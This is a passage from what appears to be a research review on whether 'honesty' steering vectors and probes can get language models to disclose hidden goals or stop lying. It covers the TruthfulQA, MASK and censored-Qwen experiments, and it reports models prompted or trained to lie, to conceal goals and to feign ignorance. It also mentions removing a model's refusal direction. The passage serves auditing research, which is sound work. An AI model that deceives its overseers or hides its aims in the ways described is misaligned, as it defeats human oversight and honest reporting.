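Later work found that TruthfulQA's true answers are recognisable by their style. According to *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of them open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and they are also a little longer and more hedged. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), showed that a simple decision tree scored 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators accepted part of the criticism in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* and released a new version. It is meant to fix a flaw in the original, where many of the wrong options paraphrase one another,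 so a model can do well by picking the odd one out.

Li and colleagues' main results come from answers the model wrote itself, so the multiple-choice shortcuts do not explain those results. The stylistic differences between TruthfulQA's true and false answers are a more serious problem, because the direction was built from those answers. A vector that points from the false answers to the true ones may partly represent a habit of opening with "no" and hedging.

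This could matter a great deal when an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden aim. A vector that makes "no" more likely would push the model towards a denial, while the vector from the parenting conversation, which makes "yes" more likely, might push it towards an admission. The answer could therefore depend on which vector the auditor uses, even though both could pass for honesty vectors.

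A better score on TruthfulQA does not show that a vector represents truth. In *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, a vector built from examples of sycophancy raised or lowered performance on the benchmark, depending on the vector's sign. The post suggests that sycophancy about opinions and untruthfulness about misconceptions share a direction. If so, part of the improvement may come from making the model less willing to agree with what people commonly say.

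A direction that tracked truth perfectly on TruthfulQA would still not settle whether a model is honest about its own goals. TruthfulQA collects popular errors, which models pick up by imitating human text. Zou and colleagues call a model dishonest when it repeats such an error even though its activations contain the right answer. This definition is broad, because a model can repeat a popular error out of habit without trying to hide anything. Correcting that habit improves the model's accuracy, which *The MASK Benchmark* separates from honesty.

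The correct answer to a question about a model's goals also depends on which model is asked, unlike the answer to whether watermelon seeds are harmful. Li and colleagues stress that their data cover only one aspect of truth-telling, which is avoiding common human misconceptions.

### How admissions get into an honesty vector

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the problem. The first, truth, is positive when the reply matches what the model believes. The second, admission, is positive when the reply agrees with the interviewer's suggestion and negative when it denies it. The third, manner, is positive when the reply sounds frank.

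An interviewer asks whether the model has a hidden aim. The model has one in the first row of the table but not in the second.

| Model | Honest reply | Dishonest reply | Honest minus dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the aim | Yes (1, 3, 2) | No (−1, −3, 0) | (2, 6, 2) |
| Does not have the aim | No (1, −3, 2) | Yes (−1, 3, 0) | (2, −6, 2) |
| Average of both rows | | | (2, 0, 2) |

If every example comes from the first row, as in the parenting conversation, the vector is (2, 6, 2), with three times as much admission as truth.

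An auditor might also use this vector on a clean model that neutrally denies having a hidden aim. The model's state is (1, −3, 0), and adding the vector changes it to (3, 3, 2). The admission number goes from negative to positive, so the model frankly confesses to an aim it does not have. The truth number also rises, even though the confession is false.

The second row fixes this. Its honest reply is a denial and its dishonest reply is a false admission, so the admission parts of the two rows are equal and opposite. They cancel in the average, which is (2, 0, 2). Adding this vector to the clean model's state gives (3, −3, 2), which is still a denial.

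A few honest denials are not enough. If they make up one pair in four, the average is (2, 3, 2), which still contains more admission than truth. It would raise the clean model's admission number to 0, halfway to a confession.

A balanced vector also has a weaker effect on a model that is concealing an aim. It moves the model from (−1, −3, 0) to (1, −3, 2), which is towards truth but not towards "yes". To produce an admission, later layers would have to combine this push towards truth with the model's beliefs about its aims. An auditor using such a vector might get fewer admissions, but each would be better evidence because the vector does not directly push the model towards "yes".

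The average still reflects how frank a reply sounds, because both honest replies sound frank and neither dishonest one does. Researchers can remove this effect in the same way, by including some pairs in which the honest reply is plainly worded and the lie begins "I'll be completely open with you".

For the parenting conversation, researchers could write a second system prompt for an adviser who takes symptoms seriously and refers families to doctors. When a parent asks this adviser the same question, the honest answer is no. However, real activations do not have labelled axes, so researchers can balance only the differences they think of. Also, the effect of an admission cancels out exactly only if true and false admissions shift the activations by the same amount.

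Zou and colleagues' pairs avoid the problem with admissions because both replies are the same sentence and the user has not asked anything, but the instruction is a weakness. The table lists what each construction puts on the honest side and what else the vector could capture.

| Construction | Honest side | Other side | What else the vector may contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Instruction to act honest, then a true statement | Instruction to act dishonest, then the same statement | The role, and the words of the instruction |
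| Casademunt and colleagues, factual pairs | Instruction to be accurate, then a true statement | Instruction to be inaccurate, then the same statement | The role, and accuracy in place of honesty |
| Wang and colleagues' single pair | True admission, frank and regretful | False denial in stock assistant wording | Admission, manner, and a move away from the assistant's usual self-description |
| Ackerman | Honest persona with a correct answer | Dishonest persona with an incorrect answer | The role, which may be most of the vector |
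| Li and colleagues | True answers to questions about misconceptions | False answers to the same questions | Opening with "no", hedging and length |
| *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* | The model's own replies under an aligned prompt | Its own replies under a malicious prompt | Obedience to the prompt, and willingness to disclose |

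## Whether the direction tracks truth or a candid role

The third premise of the argument for steering is that the direction controls whether the model says what it believes. That premise is in doubt if these vectors encode a role as well as honesty.

### Two hypotheses

On the belief hypothesis, a reply's position along the direction depends on whether the reply matches what the model believes. Adding the vector makes the model more likely to assert its beliefs. On the role hypothesis, the position depends on how frank a character the model is playing. Adding the vector makes the reply more like what a frank character would say at that point in the conversation, whether or not the model believes it. (A vector might also just make the model agree with its interviewer, which takes other experiments to detect.)

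The role hypothesis fits one influential account of what a chatbot is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters because it must do so to predict human writing well. Developers then train it to play one character, the helpful Assistant who answers users. On this account, the Assistant's goals and beliefs are like those of a character in a story.

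A model can easily invent a goal that fits the story it is given. Marks and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and started its private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned not to mention them. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training encouraged this goal. This experiment used no steering, but a vector that made the model play a candid AI could lead it to invent a goal in the same way.

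The two hypotheses make the same predictions for most factual questions, such as the one about Everest. Their predictions can differ when a model says "I do not know the answer" twice, once when it knows the answer and once when it doesn't. The two replies should lie at different points along the direction if it tracks belief, but at the same point if it reflects only how a frank speaker sounds. The test is imperfect because a situation that gives the model a reason to lie may also put it in a guarded role, which could separate the replies even if the direction doesn't track belief.

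A sincere mistake can test whether the direction instead tracks the factual truth of statements. If a model has learned the wrong date for a battle and gives it in good faith, the reply is honest under both hypotheses, so steering should not change it. Only a direction that tracks factual truth would classify the reply as false. Such a direction would be a poor guide to sincerity when a model is wrong about its own goals.

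The belief and role hypotheses differ most clearly when a model plays a frank character who says false things, such as a plain-spoken flat-earther. If the model has learned that the Earth is round, the belief hypothesis predicts that "the Earth is flat" will register as dishonest and that adding the vector will make the model drop the claim. The role hypothesis predicts that the claim will register as honest, and that adding the vector might only make it blunter. The predicted readings reverse when the model plays a spokesman hired to mislead who happens to tell the truth.

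| Reply | Matches the model's belief? | Frank speaker? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False "I do not know", in the same words as a true one | No | Sounds the same as the true one | No |
| Sincere mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flat-earther, played by a model that knows better | No | Yes | No |
| Misleading spokesman who tells the truth | Yes | No | Yes |

A direction should score a reply as honest wherever the column for the property it tracks says yes.

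### Early layers and late layers

Early evidence suggests that a model can represent the truth at one depth and the answer its role requires at another. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model whether simple statements were true or false. With the best system prompts telling it to be honest, the model was right more than 95% of the time. With the best prompts telling it to lie, it was often right less than 5% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had to work out the right answer and then give the other one.

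Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of attention heads to tell true statements from false ones under one kind of prompt, then tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many did far worse than chance, with accuracies as low as 10%, which means they usually labeled true statements false and false ones true. The researchers suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the estimate around layers 19 to 23.

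If so, the same probe direction tracks truth in an honest model's late layers and falsehood in a lying model's. In both cases it tracks the answer the model is about to give. Which hypothesis is right could therefore depend on the layer an experimenter chooses. The Llama 3.3 vectors described earlier act at layers 26 and 40. The two models may not match layer by layer, but if they do, both vectors act after the reversal.

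Campbell and colleagues also copied activations from an honest run into a lying run on the same statement. Copying all the heads in layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying only the 46 heads that mattered most raised it to 83% on the scientific facts used to choose them, and to between 40% and 72% on five other topics. The copied activations came from a run in which the model was about to give the right answer, so they may have carried that answer with them rather than switched off a lie. A fixed steering vector has no such information about the question.

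### The same denial, true and false

Al Zami and colleagues tested true and false denials with identical wording, in which a model says it does not know the answer to a hazardous question. A denial is false when other tests have shown that the model does know the answer. Llama 3.3 70B replied exactly "I do not know the answer." 190 times, and 78 of these replies were lies.

To build persona directions, the researchers had the model answer the same 30 questions in deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and in honest ones, such as a fact checker and a whistleblower. They kept only the answers that another model judged to be fully in role. Each direction is the average activation in the deceptive roles minus the average in the honest ones. The researchers rebuilt 15 roles from earlier work and added ten about knowledge, including an amnesiac witness who knows the answer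 but claims not to, and a novice who honestly doesn't know. They computed one direction from the published roles, one from the new roles and one from both sets combined.

They scored each direction by how often it ranks a lie as more deceptive than an honest reply (AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5). They also scored 1,000 random directions on the same replies, and on Llama the middle 95% of those scores reached as high as 0.733. Random directions can probably score this high because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so their activations differ in many ways unrelated to honesty.

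| Direction | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published personas | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
| Knowledge personas | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| Combined personas | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Instructed honesty (probe) | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |
| Upper edge of the random band | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |

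On Llama, none of the three persona directions did better than a random direction could. The direction built from the knowledge roles was responding to the wording of the replies, although it seemed to work well on the full set. At a fixed threshold, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest replies that claimed to know the answer. The role hypothesis predicts this pattern for a direction that reflects how a speaker sounds.

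Mistral is an exception because the published persona direction falls outside the random band. On Qwen, all three persona directions are inside the band. The Gemma result is close to uninformative because there are only 34 lies, and the replies share an opening sentence but not always the rest.

Persona directions are still good at detecting lies that differ from honest replies in manner. Over five sets of Llama's lies, the combined direction averaged 0.899, while 97.5% of directions built from randomly chosen roles scored below 0.814. But a direction that contrasts flatterers with blunt critics, and uses no role from the deceptive group, did slightly better than the combined one when the researchers left out lies about knowledge (0.936 against 0.917). Flatterers often say what they do not believe, so either hypothesis could explain this. On Qwen, the combined direction failed even on ordinary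 lies, and it still did badly after a new prompt made Qwen stay in role much more often.

The researchers built the knowledge direction without using roles. They took 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After every question, they wrote the same denial into the model's reply. They then subtracted the average activation on the unanswerable questions from the average on the answerable ones. Because the replies are identical, the subtraction removes their wording, and the remaining difference should include whether the model knows the answer. This direction exceeded the random band on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly exceeded it on Qwen.

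So these models probably do represent something about what they know while they deny knowing it. The evidence doesn't prove this, because the answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in topic and form, and a simple text classifier could tell them apart 95% of the time. The direction may show whether the model knows the answer, but it doesn't capture whether the reply denies knowing it. It works as a lie detector here because every reply is a denial. An equivalent detector for goals would need questions about goals the model is known to have and goals it is known to lack, which an auditor doesn't have.

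The instructed-honesty row matters most for steering, because its probe comes from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions like Zou and colleagues'. On Llama, this probe separates identical denials about as well as the knowledge direction does, and on Mistral it scores just above the band. This result is the table's best evidence for the belief hypothesis, because wording cannot explain a difference between identical replies. The difference could still come from the questions, or from a guarded role that hazardous questions bring on when the model knows the answer.

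The result did not carry over to lies the model was trained to tell. In Llama's version of the Gender Secret model, the lies and the honest replies are all denials, and the instructed-honesty probe scored 0.524, close to guessing. The knowledge direction, rebuilt inside the fine-tuned model, scored 0.861, while the random band reached 0.824. On Mistral's version it scored only 0.440. A hidden goal would also come from training, so this failure is more relevant to an audit than the success on prompted lies.

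### Which directions change what the model discloses

Al Zami and colleagues then steered Llama in 27 role-play scenarios. Each system prompt gives the model an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. At every token they changed the residual stream after the middle layer:

h′ = h + c‖h‖v

Here v has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation, so c = 0.3 moves every activation by 30% of its length. An AI assistant that could not see which vector was in use scored each reply 1 for disclosing the fact, 0.5 for partly disclosing it and 0 for hiding it. The table gives the average scores.

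| Vector | Pushed towards honesty | Pushed towards deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Combined personas | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Published personas | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Instructed honesty (probe) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Random direction 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Random direction 2 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Steering towards deception along either persona direction cut disclosure by more than half. The replies also began to sound like the deceptive personas, and the researchers think the steering plausibly works through their style of speaking.

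An auditor would steer toward disclosure, where the effect is weaker than in the opposite direction. Steering with the combined direction raised disclosure by 0.13 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.26), equivalent to about three and a half more full disclosures in 27 scenarios. Ackerman's vector had a similar asymmetry.

The directions that changed disclosure most did not distinguish a lie from an honest denial in the same words. The instructed-honesty probe did, but steering along it hardly changed disclosure. This counts against the belief hypothesis, which requires a single direction both to make that distinction and to change disclosure. The evidence is weak because there was only one reply per scenario, one reader, one strength and one model, and in an earlier run a shift of fixed size had no more effect than random directions. Li and colleagues also found that probe weights often make poor steering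 vectors, so a vector built from averages of the same instruction pairs might have had more effect.

A small side experiment with the knowledge direction is more worrying for auditors. With no pressure on the model to lie, subtracting the direction raised the share of replies denying knowledge from 5% to 70%, while random directions of the same size raised it by at most 10 percentage points. The model still gave the answers when asked for them directly. Steering had changed what the model said about its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, so the steered self-reports were less accurate than unsteered ones. Adding the direction had no useful effect.

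### How the instructions describe a liar

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, more than any other factor. The layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, wording explained 71.0%. Wording should matter little if every contrast between honest and dishonest instructions picked out the same belief-reporting mechanism.

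The default wording is almost the same as Zou and colleagues'. On one set of lies told under pressure, the probe trained with it scored 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 on the same set. It was the best of the probes for particular kinds of deception, but the researchers picked it after seeing the results, so its score is somewhat inflated.

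One of their examples closely matches the misleading spokesman. A system prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes and failed to deal with them promptly. The model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The role hypothesis predicts this result, because the model gives an honest reply while playing a dishonest role. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly. The default probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

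Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture an intention to deceive. That intention could belong to the model or to the character it is playing, so their conclusion does not settle whether the direction tracks truth or a candid role. Directions derived from different descriptions of a liar also overlap. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds of deception had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. When the researchers wrote new scenarios for 16 kinds of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for its own kind in only half the cases. The instructions seem to share a common component, to which the particular liar each one describes adds a good deal.

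Auditors usually use one vector for a whole interview. If the vector's effect depends on the kind of lying it was built from, one built from a person misstating facts may have little effect on a model that conceals a goal, even if vectors built from either kind could fairly be called "honesty vectors".

### When a false character speaks frankly

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, come closest to testing the flat-earther case. They studied a truth direction, so their evidence about instructed honesty is indirect. They asked Gemma 3 27B generic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied both the right and the wrong answer. They then used a classifier to find the direction that best separated the activations on right answers from those on wrong ones.

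The direction reversed when the researchers told the model that it was opposite day and gave two examples of inverted answers. Wrong answers to new questions then scored as factual. The researchers suspected that the direction reflected the answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data. The resulting direction did not reverse under that instruction.

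They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, even the improved direction had reversed for questions about chakras, classifying wrong answers as factual and right ones as non-factual. The model's own accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. On generic science questions, the model still scored 95% and the direction still classified answers correctly. The model's accuracy on questions about what it is, such as whether it is a large language model, fell from 90% to 63%.

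Lampinen and colleagues favour role play as the explanation, rather than a change in the model's beliefs during the conversation. They replayed a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Real beliefs would be unlikely to change so often. When they added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies about chakras, the readings moved much of the way back. Science-fiction stories clearly labelled as stories had much less effect, so false content alone doesn't explain the reversal, which required the model to make the claims itself.

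The readings seem to reflect what the current character believes, which for most subjects is the same as what the model knows. Neither hypothesis fully fits these results, because a measure of the speaker's frankness alone would not distinguish chakras from sound waves, and a measure of the model's own lasting beliefs should not have reversed.

Steering could also become unreliable partway through an interview. In a separate test, the researchers steered along a direction that made "yes" more likely at the start of a conversation. The same steering made "yes" less likely after the chakras conversation but kept its usual effect after a conversation about consciousness, so the reversal is hard to predict. An auditor who asks questions over many turns should keep checking the vector on questions with known answers, ideally ones close to the subject of the interview, since questions about generic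 facts would not have revealed the problem here. The changes in the readings were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so there is some reason to expect more trouble in larger models.

### Training on two words

*AntiPaSTO* makes the most ambitious claim for a direction built from personas. It trains a small adjustment to the model's weights, controlled by a coefficient from −1 to +1, so that opposite settings push the activations in opposite directions. The training data are 800 of the honest and dishonest persona pairs described earlier. The test set contains 1,360 yes-or-no moral dilemmas that the model has not seen, in which honesty often competes with loyalty or self-interest.

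On Gemma 3 1B, steering with the honesty direction changed 29.9% of the answers where honesty was at stake, and only 1.9% moved the wrong way. Telling the model to be honest or dishonest changed 10.0%. The direction was learned from two contrasting words but affected answers in quite different situations, which would be surprising if it had captured only those words.

But the dilemmas are about what someone should do, and a consistent role would also transfer to such questions. Suppose two models tell white lies when users show them their poems, and an auditor asks each whether it would tell one. A model that reports its beliefs would answer yes, while a model that plays an honest person would answer no, because honest people in stories don't tell white lies. The second model would score as more honest on the dilemmas.

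The control questions also suggest that steering affects more than honesty. They cover arithmetic and arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour, and 47.0% of the answers to them changed too. On a 7-billion-parameter model, changing the steering from dishonest to honest shifted the log-odds of the honest choice by 0.8, of correct arithmetic by 1.0 and of an arbitrary preference by 1.6. The belief hypothesis predicts the arithmetic result, since a model that knows a sum should get it right more often when it is honest. But part of the effect is probably a general push towards one answer, since the shift was even larger for arbitrary preferences.

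When the prompt told them to be dishonest, models tended to announce the pretence or refuse, but under steering they gave the dishonest answer directly. This difference from ordinary role play suggests that steering does more than ask the model to pretend, but it does not rule out that the model has fully taken on a role. The results are also mostly from small models. The default settings often failed above 4 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted steering even after a search for better settings.

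### Whose beliefs an honest answer reports

If the direction follows the current character's beliefs, it might still be what an auditor wants. Marks and colleagues describe one view on which all of a chatbot's goal-directed behaviour comes from the Assistant, and the underlying model only simulates it, as an operating system runs a program. On that view, the Assistant's goals are the ones that matter, and a vector that made the Assistant more candid without otherwise changing it would reveal them.

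A vector built from a spin doctor and a whistleblower may make the model answer as a character more like the whistleblower instead of as the Assistant, and that character would have different things to confess. The vector from the parenting conversation is a particular risk because steering toward its honest side moves the model away from the Assistant's usual description of itself. An auditor could check for this problem by asking the steered model about harmless facts that are true only of the Assistant under audit, such as a preference that its developers trained into it. If those answers change, the model is probably no longer answering as that Assistant.

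Marks and colleagues also consider models in which some of the goal-directed behaviour lies outside every character. For example, a chatbot trained to keep users engaged might learn a simple mechanism that switches between personas until one holds the user's attention. No persona would need to have engagement as a goal. Al Zami and colleagues cite a similar possibility, in which a model deceives by switching to a persona that doesn't know the answer, although "no persona is ever lying". Marks and colleagues do not know whether current models contain such mechanisms. In a model that did, honesty steering could work perfectly and the character would still deny the goal, because the character would not have it.

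## What steering does to lies about known facts

Honesty steering is easiest to test on questions with known answers, because researchers can check both what the model believes and whether the steered answer is true. In the main tests of this kind, steering usually made models more truthful, but the gains were uneven, and prompting or a little extra training often worked as well or better.

### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

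*The MASK Benchmark* has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A human-written pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. For example, it could ask for a press statement on behalf of someone who would look better if poverty were lower. In separate conversations, the researchers ask a neutral question about the same proposition three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.

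Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers differ, the tested model has no settled belief to lie about. If they agree but the reply under pressure gives a different answer, that reply is a lie. A reply that gives no definite answer is evasive. The true answer is used only for a separate accuracy score.

The researchers avoided offering new evidence in the pressure prompts, because a model that had changed its mind would not be lying. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. In another check, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier replies were true. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. GPT-4o usually acknowledged the falsehood once the pressure was removed, which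 partly answers the objection that the model is only writing fiction. The answer is only partial because a model writing fiction could also acknowledge that a character's lie was false.

The scoring is less suited to auditing. The honesty score is 100% minus the percentage of lies, so evasive replies count the same as truthful ones. Suppose a model lies in 50 examples out of 100, tells the truth in 30 and evades in 20. If steering turns 20 of the lies into evasions, the score rises from 50% to 70%, but the model tells the truth no more often, and an auditor asking about its goals would learn nothing new. MASK also leaves out lies of omission, which are an easy way to hide a goal.

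### Training the shift into the model

The MASK researchers tried to raise the score with low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), a method that Zou and colleagues introduced. Ordinary steering adds a vector each time the model runs, whereas LoRRA trains the model to produce the shifted activations itself.

For each training input x, the researchers compute the usual difference between an honest instruction (x⁺) and a dishonest one (x⁻) at a chosen layer:

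v = a(x⁺) − a(x⁻)

The training target is the activation on the plain input, moved towards honesty by a coefficient α:

t = a(x) + αv

They then add a small set of trainable weights to earlier layers and train them to minimise ‖a′(x) − t‖², the squared distance between the adapted model's activation a′(x) and the target t. After training, the model needs only the plain input, with no vector or instruction to be honest.

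The researchers compared LoRRA with a short system prompt asking the model to be honest and truthful. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the prompt raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points and LoRRA raised it by 6.6. On the 13-billion model, the prompt raised it by 8.8 points and LoRRA by 13.1. Each method did better on one of the two models, so the experiment doesn't show that changing activations works better than asking for honesty. It also had no random-direction control, and some of the gains could come from evasion.

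### Spreading the push over many layers

Most honesty vectors act at one layer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, spread the push over the whole model. They build a separate direction for every layer from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts, using principal component analysis as Zou and colleagues did. The coefficient at layer ℓ then follows a bell curve:

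α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ²)

The centre μ is the middle layer, and σ sets the width of the curve. In a 32-layer model with σ = 4, for instance, layer 16 gets the full steering strength, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, layers 8 and 24 get 14%, and the first and last layers get almost none.

The table shows MASK honesty scores, in percent, for seven models.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
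|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

The bell curve beat no steering on all seven models and beat single-layer steering on six. It also beat LoRRA on both models where the researchers compared the two (38.0 against 28.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, and 33.9 against 29.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B).

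Single-layer steering made two of the Qwen models less honest, even though the researchers had searched for the best layer and strength on a quarter of the benchmark. The drop was larger when they divided the same total strength equally among a band of layers around the best single layer. Llama's score fell to 11.9, well below its score without steering, and Qwen 2.5 7B's fell to 23.9. So a vector that researchers have good reason to call an honesty vector can make a model more dishonest if it acts in the wrong layers, and they could detect this only because they had the correct answers.

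Another comparison, labelled "random", scored 27.6 on Llama and 29.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B. It keeps the honesty directions but splits the steering strength among the layers at random. The study therefore doesn't show the effect of steering equally strongly in a random direction. It also doesn't report whether the steered text stayed coherent. The final scores cover the whole benchmark, including the quarter used for tuning.

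It is unclear how much of the gain is real disclosure. Góral and colleagues say their score compares the model's statement with its belief, but they don't explain how they score evasive replies. Their low starting scores suggest that they may give credit only to replies that match the belief. If so, switching from lying to evading wouldn't raise the score, and the improvement is more useful to an auditor than the same rise on the original scale.

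Even with the bell curve, none of the seven models reached 40%. Better vectors may do more, since *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports a rise from 53.6% to 81.2% on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

### Steering against fine-tuning and prompting

Lies on MASK come from the prompt, but an auditor worries mainly about lies that come from training. Wang and colleagues, who wrote the parenting conversation behind the admission pair, tested both kinds in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, November 2025). Three of their five test settings involve models explicitly trained to lie.

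According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research papers, the 32 model organisms in the suite answered honestly 27% of the time on average. The best single method was to fine-tune the models on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception, using subjects unrelated to the tests. This raised the average to 52%, and adding certain prompts raised it to 65%. Honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

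*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that Wang and colleagues' steering cut the rate of dishonesty by about 15%. If that figure refers to the same average, steering would have raised honesty from 27% to about 38%. On the same measure, fine-tuning cut dishonesty by 34%, and fine-tuning with prompting cut it by 52%.

The success of fine-tuning makes it harder to blame steering's weak result on the models having nothing to disclose. The fine-tuning data did not contain the facts the models were lying about, so at least some of the models must have had the right answers available. The lies that remained are harder to interpret, because *Did you lie?* raises doubts about what trained model organisms believe. Steering's weak result also comes from particular vectors, and Herbster and colleagues think their own steering did better because they used better contrast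 data and a full search over layers.

### Facts that a model has learned to censor

Casademunt and colleagues used Chinese models, whose developers have trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects, to avoid relying on models that researchers had trained to lie for an experiment. When asked about the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for example, the Qwen3 models usually give false or misleading answers but occasionally answer correctly. The correct answers suggest that the models have the knowledge and withhold it.

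To build the test, the researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and had Qwen3-32B answer each one five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, using 10 for tuning and 90 for the final test. The answer key comes from GPT-4.1-mini, which answers freely on these subjects. The researchers sampled 20 of its answers to each question and split them into single facts, such as that Liu Xiaobo was a main drafter of "Charter 08". They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of the answers and a model from another company judged it correct, which left more than 1,500 facts.

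Each Qwen model then answered each question ten times. For every fact, another model judged whether the reply mentioned it, contradicted it or left it out. This is more informative than MASK's single score because evasion earns no credit, and if a model makes more true and more false claims, the counts of mentioned and contradicted facts both rise.

The researchers compared two steering vectors, one from the parenting adviser's admission and denial, and one from the 306 pairs of true statements under instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. On the 10 tuning questions, both vectors raised the overall honesty score by similar amounts, but only the vector from factual statements reduced the number of lies, so they used it for the final test. The admission vector may have raised the score by making the model say more without making it more careful about what it said. Ten questions is a small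 sample, but the finding matters because Sheshadri and colleagues use the admission vector to interview models about hidden behaviours.

The next table combines the ten replies to each question. A fact counts as mentioned if the replies state it correctly more often than they contradict it, and as contradicted if they contradict it more often. The figures are percentages of all the facts.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, mentioned | Qwen3-32B, contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B, mentioned | Qwen3-VL-8B, contradicted |
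|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 68.8 | 22.2 | 26.5 | 43.8 |
| Honesty or accuracy prompt | 76.1 | 19.6 | 26.9 | 42.0 |
| Steering with the factual vector | 84.9 | 9.9 | 39.5 | 37.0 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.7 | 9.0 | 42.5 | 38.0 |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9 | 8.3 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3 | 16.6 | 73.2 | 20.2 |
| Sampling without a chat template | 85.1 | 7.5 | 60.9 | 22.1 |

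In few-shot prompting, the researchers put 16 questions from TruthfulQA before the sensitive one, with correct answers the model had given earlier. They also prompted the model without a chat template, the formatting that marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. Without the template, the model continues the prompt as a document. The document shows a "censored Chinese AI" dodging the question, then introduces an "Unbiased AI" and leaves the model to write its answer.

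On the larger model, steering is one of the best methods. It more than halves the number of contradicted facts, and its scores are within the margin of error of the other leading methods. On the smaller model, it does far worse than fine-tuning and sampling without a template, and the drop in contradicted facts is small enough to be noise.

The results for single replies suggest that steering went wrong on the smaller model because it made the model say more without making it less likely to include a falsehood. Steering raised the share of facts that an average reply mentioned from 14.1% to 23.0% and cut outright refusals from 17.6% to 9.7%. But the share of replies containing at least one contradiction hardly changed (45.4% before, 46.4% after). On the larger model, that share fell from 36.6% to 24.8%.

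### Honesty, or less ability to hide

Removing the refusal direction gives almost the same results as honesty steering on both models. Researchers find the refusal direction by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, then delete it from the model's weights. That contrast has nothing to do with lying, so the similar results cast some doubt on whether the steering vector acts on honesty. The two methods could work in different ways and happen to score alike. Or steering might mostly weaken the caution that sensitive subjects trigger, so that the model states what it already knows.

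Few-shot prompting also improved honesty, even when the example exchanges were random chat unrelated to truthfulness, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of the best techniques appear to work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. But adding random noise to the activations had very little effect, which is some evidence that the direction of the steering vector matters. The noise test is not quite a random-direction control, which would add one fixed random vector of the same size throughout.

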